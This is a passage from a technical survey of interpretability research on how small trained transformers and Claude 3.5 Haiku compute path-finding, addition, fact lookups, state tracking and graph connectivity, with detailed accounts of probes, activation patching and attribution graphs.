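Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but protected both mechanisms by leaving unchanged what the last two heads read from the registers and the children's tokens. The model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths, which suggests that the paper hasn't missed a major mechanism. But this test doesn't separate the contribution of the registers from that of the rule of thumb, and it is easier to pass because it makes fewer swaps.

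### An independent rerun

Maltoni and Ferrara started from the published code and data and found two problems. First, the code measured accuracy per token, although the paper describes its figure as the share of complete paths that are correct. The difference could matter. If its errors were independent, a model that gets 99.7% of tokens right would write a seven-node path without error about 98% of the time.

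The second problem was in how the code generated trees. It first built the path to the goal and then attached the other nodes in numerical order, so the trees were not the uniform random sample the paper describes. As a result, whenever a parent was off the path, its child had a higher number. A model could therefore infer from an edge such as 14→4 that 14 was on the path, without any climbing.

The tree with root 9 doesn't have this flaw, because its edges 14→4, 4→3 and 3→2 are all off the path. At least some of the prompts Brinkmann and colleagues analysed must have come from another source or another version of the code.

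After fixing both problems, Maltoni and Ferrara trained a model with the same architecture to 99.9% accuracy on complete paths. They also removed the original study's separate parent and child tokens for each node, which turned out to be unnecessary. They say their experiments confirmed the original findings, but the figures they give are for accuracy, and they report no new probes or patches for the registers. They also say researchers don't yet fully understand how the model merges partial paths.

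The flaw in the data had a much larger effect on another version of the task. Maltoni and Ferrara removed one edge from each tree and trained models to answer only whether the root was still connected to the leaf. Accuracy reached 80–90% with the flawed trees but was around 50–60%, little better than guessing, with the corrected ones. A researcher who had tested only this version on the flawed trees could have concluded that the model was searching the tree when it was relying on the numbering.

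### The order of the edges

The model was trained on shuffled edge lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed it only on lists in backward order, which start with the edges at the leaves and end with those at the root. Backward lists are a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and edge order affects where parallel climbs can happen.

To climb past 14, the child's token in the edge 14→10 needs information from the edge that leads to 14. In backward order, that edge always comes later, so the causal mask prevents the token from attending to it. Only positions near the end of the list can attend to enough edges to climb far. This probably explains why the registers in the paper's examples are at positions such as 36, 41 and 44 in a list of 45 tokens.

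When the edges are listed in other orders, the children's tokens can climb the tree too. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this in a six-layer model with one head per layer, trained on the same kind of task. In one tree, the token for 10 in 14→10 attended to the edge 7→14 in one layer and to the edge 8→7 in the next. They called this "edge backtracking" and noted that it doesn't happen when the list is in backward order. Some heads at the path positions also seemed to attend back over two to four edges at once, which would be possible if the edge tokens had already climbed part of the way.

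Their evidence was mostly attention patterns from a few examples, and they said they did not understand the last two layers. But it suggests that backward order makes the mechanism look unusually regular. On a shuffled list, the number and location of the parallel climbs may vary between prompts. Brinkmann and colleagues mention preliminary observations of similar mechanisms in other orders, with different register tokens, but give no measurements.

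### Do transformers prefer parallel strategies?

Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers may have a general bias towards "highly parallelized strategies" for search, planning and reasoning. A plausible reason is that a layer applies the same weights at every position, so a head trained to climb from the goal can also climb from a node stored at any other position, with few extra parameters.

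One model can't establish a general bias, though, and this model's design may have favoured registers. It has only one head per layer, so the final position can easily follow only one climb, and additional climbs have to take place elsewhere. With several heads per layer, the final position could have followed more than one climb itself.

The training data also made the algorithm easier to learn. The trees had paths of many lengths, and even a long path ends with easy predictions, because its last nodes are close to the goal. Maltoni and Ferrara found that their model learned shorter paths and the nodes near the goal first. It could learn to climb one edge, then two, and add the parallel climbs when they became necessary.

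In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed these easier cases. Their graphs have a central node with several branches of equal length, and the model has to write only the first node of the branch that leads to the goal. They trained each model on a single branch length. An eight-layer transformer with one head per layer learned most versions of the task with three-node branches but failed with four-node branches, and adding layers or heads didn't help.

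Eight layers should be enough to climb a four-node branch one edge at a time, so the model didn't fail for lack of depth. It didn't learn even the serial algorithm. In most of the successful models, attention was concentrated on the correct branch and moved backwards from the goal, while in the failed ones it was spread almost evenly over all the branches. The failed models did no better than guessing, so there is no reason to think they were searching in parallel, although Xu and colleagues describe evenly spread attention as consistent with "parallel or blind search".

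These experiments don't rule out a bias towards parallel strategies. None of the successful models needed a parallel strategy, since three nodes fit easily into eight layers. The experiments do show that the architecture alone doesn't determine which search algorithm a transformer learns, or whether it learns one. Models that learn to search can also differ greatly in what they compute in parallel. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes models that search from every node of a graph at once, instead of from a goal and a few registers.

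## Checking other small trained models: addition, comparison, state tracking and graph search

Besides the path-finding model, researchers have reverse-engineered small transformers trained to add numbers, compare facts, track rearrangements and search graphs. Several of these models compute partial results in parallel, but whether a model learns to do this, and which results it computes, often depends on the training data.

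### Adding numbers column by column

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. The model reads a prompt such as 54321+77779= and writes the answer, 132100, from left to right. Because carries travel from right to left, the model has to write each digit before it has written any of the columns that might send a carry to it.

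Quirke and Barez describe three simple operations on a column, meaning the two digits in the same place. "Base add" gives the last digit of the column's sum. "Make carry" checks whether the sum is at least 10. "Make sum 9" checks whether the sum is 9, because then the column passes on a carry if it receives one.

In their account, each head handles a different column, and the MLP combines the results. For the thousands digit of 54321+77779, the heads supply:

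| Column | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 4+7 = 11 | Last digit 1 |
| Hundreds | 3+7 = 10 | Sends a carry |
| Tens | 2+7 = 9 | Makes no carry of its own |

The MLP adds the carry to the 1 and gets 2, which is correct. For the hundreds digit, every head moves one column to the right. The hundreds column gives 0, the tens column sums to 9, and the units column produces a carry (1+9 = 10). The tens column passes that carry on, so the hundreds digit is 1.

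The first column has ten possible results, the next has three (carry, sum of 9, or neither) and the last has two. This gives 60 combinations, few enough for the MLP to learn as a table, though Quirke and Barez say they haven't proven experimentally that it does. Their ablations do show that the heads have different roles. Disabling the head for the digit's own column raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other two raised it only to 0.08.

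The model learned the digits semi-independently, with a separate loss curve for each. Quirke and Barez call the digits parallel streams of work, but when the model writes an answer, it computes them one after another, each in a different forward pass. The parallelism that saves depth is inside each stream, where three heads in one layer handle three columns.

It is less clear that the heads output finished subresults. A head that splits its attention evenly between two digits outputs an average of two vectors. This average can encode the sum of the digits, but checking whether the sum reaches 10 requires a nonlinear step, which the MLP may well perform. Disabling a head removes the digits along with anything the head computed from them, so the ablations can't show whether its output was a finished subresult.

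The division of work is easier to see with two layers. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that in two-layer models without a causal mask, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns need a carried one, and the MLP adds it. The model therefore computes all the column sums in the same layer, before it deals with carries. Small models with a causal mask used the same scheme.

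### A carry that crosses several columns

The one-layer model gets 445+555 = 1000 wrong. Written with five digits, the sum is 00445+00555. The thousands column sums to 0, so the 1 in the answer has to come from a carry. The hundreds and tens columns each sum to 9, so they would pass on a carry but don't make one. The carry comes from the units column, which is one column too far away for the algorithm to use when it computes the thousands digit. The pseudocode that Quirke and Barez give for the model therefore produces 000000 instead of 001000.

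A later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that the one-layer model answers 555+446 with 0901. An algorithm with no check for sums of 9 would give that answer, whereas the earlier pseudocode gives 0001. Both papers report that the model fails on long carries, but they differ on how far it can follow one.

A model can handle carries of any length by giving each column one of three labels: 1 if the column always sends a carry, 0 if it never does, and U if it sends one only when it receives one. To combine two neighbouring columns, the model keeps the higher column's label unless it is U, in which case the model takes the lower column's. In 445+555, the hundreds and tens are both U, so together they are U. Combining them with the units column, which is 1, gives 1, so the thousands digit receives a carry.

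Each label is a function from the incoming carry to the outgoing carry, so a model can combine columns in pairs, as it can with the inputs of an automaton. Combining eight columns this way takes three rounds.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models for addition, subtraction or both, nearly all with at least two layers, and put rare cases such as long carries into 60% of the training questions. Of them, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. Extra examples of long carries sped up the training of a one-layer model but didn't lower its final loss, and giving it four or five heads didn't help either. The smallest model that did much better had two layers and three heads.

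One layer could be enough in principle. A head could weight each column ten times as heavily as the one to its right, which would add up the lower columns as ordinary numbers, and the MLP could check whether the total was large enough to carry. But the model would have to distinguish 999 from 1,000 in a weighted average, and training didn't produce such a solution.

In four of the accurate models, Quirke and colleagues swapped the carry that decided a digit, and only that digit changed. This is good evidence that the models use a carry resolved over several columns. However, the resolved carry appeared only when the model was about to write the digit, and no experiment identified which head, if any, selects the deciding column, so the experiments don't show whether the models combine the labels in pairs or one column at a time.

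### Comparing two facts and chaining two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on two tasks that each need two stored facts. In the comparison task, the prompt gives an attribute and two entities, such as age, Anna and Ben, and the model must answer whether Anna is younger than Ben, older or the same age. In the composition task, the prompt gives one entity and two relations, such as Anna, mother and birthplace, and the model must name the birthplace of Anna's mother. A model can look up the two ages independently, but it must identify Anna's mother before it can look up the mother's birthplace.

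The models first memorised the training examples and learned the general rule much later, a pattern known as grokking. On composition, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to then it had never answered more than 9.2% of new questions correctly. It took about 50 times as many steps to answer nearly all of them correctly.

Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens and swapped activations between runs to trace how the trained models reached their answers:

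| | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| By layer 5 | Anna's age is at her position and Ben's at his | Anna's mother is at the first relation's position |
| Layers 5 to 8 | Compare the ages and choose the answer | Look up the mother's birthplace |
| Where the facts are | Lower layers | Lower layers, with a second copy of some facts in the upper layers |

The comparison model meets the conditions for parallel subproblem solving fairly well. The two ages are distinct, and changing Anna to someone else didn't change what the vector at Ben's position represented in layer 5. Because a layer applies the same weights at every position, it can look up both ages at the same time, though finding both in layer 5 doesn't prove that they formed in the same layers.

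To test how general the rules were, Wang and colleagues trained the models on some facts individually but never in two-fact questions. The comparison model could still answer new questions that used these facts, but the composition model got none of its corresponding questions right, even after two million training steps.

Their explanation is that the comparison model needs each fact in only one place. Once Anna's age is stored in the lower layers, the model can use it in any comparison. The composition model needs its second fact in the upper layers, and training leads it to store a fact there only if some training question uses that fact as the second step. A fact that appeared only on its own in training stays in the lower layers, where the second look-up can't reach it.

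Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the last four layers share their weights with the first four, so that any stored fact was available in both sets of layers. The composition model then learned to answer these questions too, though much more slowly than the ordinary ones. This result supports the explanation better than the circuit diagram alone does.

How quickly the models grokked depended on the ratio of two-fact examples to single facts, not on the amount of training data. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything means storing 8.2 items per fact, whereas the general method needs at most two copies of each fact. This difference grows with the ratio, and training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favours the method that stores less. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new composition questions before it had finished fitting the training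 data. Stronger weight decay also made generalisation faster, as we would expect from this explanation.

### Combining rearrangements in a tree

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements.

Take five cups in the order ABCDE and four swaps: places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. One swap at a time, the order becomes BACDE, BCADE, BCDAE and finally BCDEA. The tree-like method, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, needs only two rounds:

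| Round | Swaps combined | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | Move the cup in place 1 to place 3 |
| 1 | Third and fourth | Move the cup in place 3 to place 5 |
| 2 | All four | Move the cup in place 1 to place 5 |

The cups in between shift one place to the left each time. The rule for the last two swaps is the same whichever cup is in place 3, so the model can form it at the same time as the rule for the first two. A hundred rearrangements take seven rounds, which fits within the 12 layers of Pythia-160M.

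To see which method the models used, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a prompt, then restored the original vectors at the start of the sequence in one layer. This brings back the original answer only if those vectors still hold the information that later positions need. The stretch that had to be restored was exponentially longer in higher layers, whereas it would grow by one position per layer in a model that updates the order once per layer. Linear probes also recovered the final order for exponentially longer sequences at higher layers, and attention formed a rough tree with some crossing links.

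Li and colleagues caution that the real mechanism may be more complex, since the algorithm requires these patterns but finding them doesn't prove that the models use it. The patterns do rule out one-by-one updating in these models.

Other models learned a mixed method that first computed the parity of the whole sequence (whether it amounted to an odd or even number of swaps), then used a tree to find the rest. Parity doesn't need a tree, because a head can count the odd rearrangements by attending to them. In one model with three objects, a head in an early layer gave odd rearrangements significantly more attention than even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a model that used only the tree, no head did this at more than about 3% of lengths. Parity rules out three of the six possible orders, and a probe on early layers gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as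 expected if the model had computed only parity by then.

The purely tree-like models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the mixed models, parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the full order did, so the part that used the tree failed first.

Architecture and starting weights influenced the choice of method much more than model size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn the pure tree if they had been pre-trained on text and the mixed method if they hadn't. Li and colleagues could also steer the choice by training models on other data first. Parity led to the mixed method, even in pre-trained Pythia models, while sequences with statistical patterns resembling topics in text led to the pure tree. Random sequences had no such effect.

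None of the models used a fully parallel method with a fixed number of layers, although such a method exists for three objects, where a model can count swaps and rotations separately.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* studies models that search a graph from every node at once. Each prompt lists one-way links between nodes, then gives a start node and a goal node. The model must name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The main models had six layers, with one attention head per layer and no causal mask.

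The proposed algorithm stores, at each node's position, the set of nodes reachable from it. Suppose the graph is the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5. After some layers, position 1 might hold {1, 2, 3} and position 3 might hold {3, 4, 5}. Both sets were built in the same layers, and neither depended on the other. In the next layer, position 1 attends to position 3 and merges the sets into {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. If every merge joins the largest sets available, the distance covered can double with each layer, as in pointer doubling, except that each position stores a whole set instead of one destination. The model could also search backwards, storing for each node the nodes that can reach it.

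To reconstruct the computation, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time and kept those that affected the answer. They then altered the input tokens and positions to find what each remaining attention step depended on, and linked the steps into a graph. They found an unbroken series of merges along the correct path for almost all examples in the trained models. They didn't find one when they applied the same procedure to a network with random weights.

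This control makes it unlikely that the method finds merging everywhere. However, the researchers discarded attention steps that were neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal, and they acknowledge that other algorithms or rules of thumb may run alongside the merging. Many merges also joined smaller sets than they could have. The models had more layers than the task needed, so training did not require them to double the distance every time.

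The training graphs determined whether a model learned to search reliably. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did badly on longer searches, even at distances that its training data occasionally included. A model trained on star-shaped graphs, in which several chains lead from a centre, did better, but its results were still uneven. The researchers then built a balanced set in which all search distances were equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't work. A model trained on this set was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. When the researchers limited the training distances to at most 12 steps, the model could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

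As the graphs grew, the share of eight-layer runs that learned the task within a fixed amount of training fell almost to zero. Eight rounds of doubling cover 256 steps, so a lack of layers probably isn't the cause. Larger models reached an early plateau faster, but they didn't consistently need less training to get from there to a full solution.

Letting the models write out their search made the task possible with only three or four layers, but the models still had more difficulty on larger graphs. So shortening the serial computation in each forward pass didn't remove the learning problem.

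### When training graphs reach too far

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain why some models learn a rule of thumb even when they have enough layers for an algorithm. They trained models to predict which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. The important property is the graph's diameter, which they define as the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes.

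They study a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate and has no MLPs. They prove that with L layers and non-negative weights, it can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ, but not every graph with a larger diameter. The reach triples with each layer because attention uses stored neighbourhoods twice, first to match positions and then to copy from them. If each position stores the nodes within r links, two positions can match when their neighbourhoods overlap, so they can be up to 2r links apart. Copying the other position's neighbourhood extends the reach to 3r. Starting from direct links, the first layer reaches 3 links and the second reaches 9.

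The competing rule of thumb predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many links. This often works on random graphs but fails on a graph made of two separate groups, each with every node linked to every other node in the group. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random 20-node graphs. It solved almost every new graph of the same kind but almost none made of two separate ten-node chains, although the longest path in such a chain has only nine links.

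The cause is training graphs in which some connected nodes are too far apart for the model's layers. The algorithm can't find these connections, so only the rule of thumb reduces the loss on them. Disconnected graphs favor the algorithm, because the rule of thumb predicts connections that don't exist. Which method the model learns depends on the balance between these two kinds of graph.

Ye and colleagues then trained the two-layer transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine, and it generalised to the separate chains. In the simplified models, they also measured how the weights changed and found that the part implementing the rule of thumb almost disappeared. The evidence for the ordinary transformer is mainly its accuracy at different distances and on new kinds of graph, so it is less certain that this model uses the same internal algorithm.

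Removing too many long paths causes a different problem, as one-layer models trained only on graphs with a diameter of up to two didn't generalize to the longer test chains. Training worked best when it included graphs up to the limit of three and none beyond it, though a small share beyond the limit did little harm.

### Conditions that recur, and where they fail

In the clearest parallel cases, the model applies one operation to many parts of the input: adding a column, looking up an attribute, composing two rearrangements or merging two sets. Composing facts also repeats one operation, but the second look-up has to happen in a later layer with different weights, so an ordinary transformer must learn the look-up twice.

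Training also has to favor the general method. Depending on the task, this meant using many two-fact examples per fact, more examples with long carries, or graphs on which rules of thumb fail. But harder examples help only if the model has enough layers to solve them. They didn't fix the one-layer adder, and in Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on examples too hard for the model to solve made the model perform worse.

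A model can fail to learn a task even with favourable data and enough layers, as happened with the large search graphs. Architecture and task also don't determine which parallel method a model learns. In Li and colleagues' experiments, changing only the order of the training data could switch a model between the pure tree and the mixed method. A circuit found in one trained model is therefore only a hypothesis about another, even if both have the same design and get the same answers right.

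## Tracing parallel paths in a pretrained model: mental addition

Researchers can propose a role for every part of a small trained model, but a commercial language model has far too many parts for that. Two papers from the AI company Anthropic partly analyse its lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a range of tasks. One task is to complete 36+59= without writing any steps. Haiku seems to estimate the size of the sum and find its last digit along separate paths, then combine the results.

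### Building an attribution graph

Single neurons are hard to use in this kind of analysis because most respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its artificial neurons, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.

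Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which isn't accurate enough on its own. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. So the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale vectors between sublayers at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

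Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the earlier feature s, w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the later feature t, and A(s→t) is what s adds to t's input. The contributions to t add together, so the researchers can trace how much of t's input came from each source. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt to the output.

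The full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning removes the nodes and connections with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, with a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because the replacement model could reach the same output in a different way. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in Haiku itself, usually by setting them to the negative of their normal values, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

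### Two paths to 95

To find out what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activation at the equals sign against the two numbers. A feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal stripes, while one that depends on the last digits produces a grid.

For 36+59, the main features form these two paths:

| What the features respond to | Size of the sum | Last digit |
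|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Something near 57 | A number ending in 9 |
| The pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A 6 and a 9 as last digits |
| The sum | About 92 | Ends in 5 |

Later features combine "about 92" with "ends in 5" to give 95. These labels are the researchers' approximations. The full diagram also includes a path of intermediate precision that helps estimate the size of the sum.

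The features in the middle row work like entries in a memorised addition table. They are necessary because a feature can't detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Before the activation threshold, its input is one term that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. If f(a, b) is this total, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. The model first needs features for particular pairs, which features for the sum can then use, so each path is a short serial computation.

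### Why neither path is enough

Two numbers from 0 to 99 can have twenty different sums that end in 5, from 5 to 195. If "about 92" means anything from 88 to 97, the size path leaves ten possible answers, and only one of them, 95, ends in 5.

This works only if the estimate is fairly good. An estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85, so the closer candidate is correct. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten.

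The tens digits alone don't give a close enough estimate. A 3 and a 5 in the tens place allow any sum from 30+50 = 80 to 39+59 = 98, which includes both 85 and 95. The method taught in school settles this with a carry, but a final digit of 5 doesn't determine the carry, because 2+3 and 6+9 both end in 5 and only 6+9 reaches ten. The size path therefore has to use the approximate size of the whole numbers, such as that 59 is almost 60.

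### Suppressing one path at a time

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit features of either number, the later last-digit features weakened, but the size features stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features of either number weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path. Neither path seems to depend on the other's result.

The changes in the answer were less predictable. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against interpreting the exact numbers too closely. When they suppressed the features for the pair 6 and 9, the model spread its probability over a range of about five numbers, roughly as we would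 expect if the estimate remained but the last digit was lost.

Some of the agreement with the graph may also be automatic. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the method holds a range of layers fixed while it makes the change, so direct effects within that range have to match the graph. They consider effects on the model's answers the most important evidence. The interventions also keep attention patterns fixed, so they would miss any influence one path has on the other through changes in those patterns.

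### The same features outside arithmetic

The feature for a 6 and a 9 as last digits is also active in texts that contain no sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where one observation started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In another text, it was active just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

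In a more specific test on the journal example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the suppression experiments because the replacement should produce a particular wrong digit, 8, and it did. The result also makes it unlikely that the feature just stores the answer to 36+59.

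The features can also supply intermediate results. For (4+5)*3, Haiku correctly gives 27. The features for 4+5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also activate later features that use 9 as a step towards 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour using 9 as a step over giving it as the answer.

### How Haiku explained its answer

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They computed a graph for the answer it had given in this conversation and found the same two paths and the same kinds of features as in the shorter prompt.

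The model's explanation is partly right, because the model does seem to look up 6 plus 9. But the graph shows no step that carries a 1 to the tens, and suppressing the last-digit path left the size path mostly intact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do mental arithmetic without such examples. The model produces its explanation in later forward passes, and training doesn't necessarily make that explanation match the computation that produced the 95. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it worked in parallel.

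### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already proposed that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules. They studied the open-weight models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In their account, many MLP neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For 226−68, for example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Together, the neurons give 158 the highest score, although no single neuron identifies it.

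The researchers first found the attention heads and MLPs that matter for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. This circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer on prompts the model gets right. About 200 neurons in each middle or late MLP were enough for good performance, and 91% of these neurons matched at least one type of rule. The 96% figure shows that the researchers found the right components, but not that the rules explain everything those components do.

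Disabling all the neurons for one type of rule gives more direct evidence. On prompts that fitted the rule, this lowered accuracy by an average of 29% from a starting accuracy of 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. The model could still get many answers right because several other rules applied to each prompt.

The model's errors also fit this account. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker. A shortage of rules therefore doesn't explain the errors.

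### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nine values capture much of what the vector at a number's token contributes to addition. One is the number a itself. The others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T works like a dial that makes one turn every T units. The dials and the straight line for a together form a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each dial.

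| Dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total after removing full turns | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The second dial gives the whole answer in principle, but one unit is only 3.6°, so a small error changes the result. On the first dial, one unit is 36°, which makes the last digit much more reliable. Ameisen and colleagues see Haiku's features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of this method, although some important ones, such as a feature for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the periodic description.

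Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing the vector at the first number's token with the helix's nine-value approximation of it. At the most effective layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

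In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with values from periodic formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance the model had with the neurons' real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model performs the rotation using identities such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they couldn't isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

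### Comparing the accounts

The three accounts lead to different predictions about what an intervention should do:

| Account | Models | Prediction | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and last-digit paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer test model | Without last-digit features, the answer stays about the right size | No overall figure |
| Collection of heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | Disabling one rule mainly harms prompts that fit it | 96% for the circuit, less direct evidence for the rules |
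| Rotation on a helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Nine values can stand in for a number's vector | About 75% for the neuron formulas in GPT-J |

The percentages measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the accounts. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a maths problem.

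Neurons could implement simple rules and also operate on a helix, although a survey of earlier work in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still lists these accounts as alternatives. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August. Llama seems to compute 6+8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, rather than move around a circle of twelve months.

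To test this, they took the part of the vector that carries the result in month questions and patched it into ordinary addition prompts. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. They also identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that take part in addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for a dial with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

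These clusters have simple response patterns, as the heuristic account predicts, and they write to the periodic directions that the helix account predicts. The two accounts therefore seem to describe, at least in part, the same mechanism. However, the periodic features may not be the whole mechanism, because Feucht and colleagues had to scale them up to ten times their normal size to change the answer.

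Other work suggests that the details vary between models and tasks. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which MLPs approximated the size of the sum while attention layers did the modular arithmetic. In GPT-J, MLPs do most of the work for both. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model adds several longer numbers, its internal states cluster by the next digit and, within each cluster, by the incoming carry. So the lack of a carrying step in Haiku's graph for 36+59 doesn't show that language models never represent carries.

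### Subproblems, or constraints on one answer?

The size and last-digit paths don't quite meet the strict definition of parallel subproblem solving, because they don't handle clearly different parts of the task. The last digit could count as a subresult, like the digits that small addition models compute separately. But the size path uses both full numbers, including some information about their last digits, so it produces a rough estimate of the whole sum.

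A model that loses the 7 in (3+4)×(2+6) has nothing to multiply by 8, but it can lose the last digit in 36+59 and still have an answer close to 95. The two addition paths are therefore better described as partial constraints on one answer.

The evidence for independence is better. The Haiku interventions support it, and the Llama neurons support it more strongly, because neurons in the same MLP can't use each other's outputs. The Llama results also provide evidence about timing. Just before the layer 18 MLP, the final position held both inputs in a form the researchers could change, and just after the MLP, it held the result.

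Attribution graphs are much less informative about timing, because one cross-layer feature can represent a computation that the real model repeats over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. Two paths that look simultaneous in a cross-layer graph may therefore form over different layers in the real model.

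Haiku's addition is therefore good evidence that a pretrained model can combine partial computations that don't depend on each other. It isn't evidence that the model can solve two separate problems at once. Working in parallel also doesn't save much depth here, because adding two-digit numbers with a carry takes only a few dependent steps.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. Anthropic says that even a short prompt takes a few hours of human work to understand. Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can plot every feature over every possible sum. Before they did so, they thought the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was a general feature for sums ending in 5.

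Error nodes are a more basic problem because they feed into other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where they come from. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the model's refusal. The replacement model can also respond differently from the original to a disturbance. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers.

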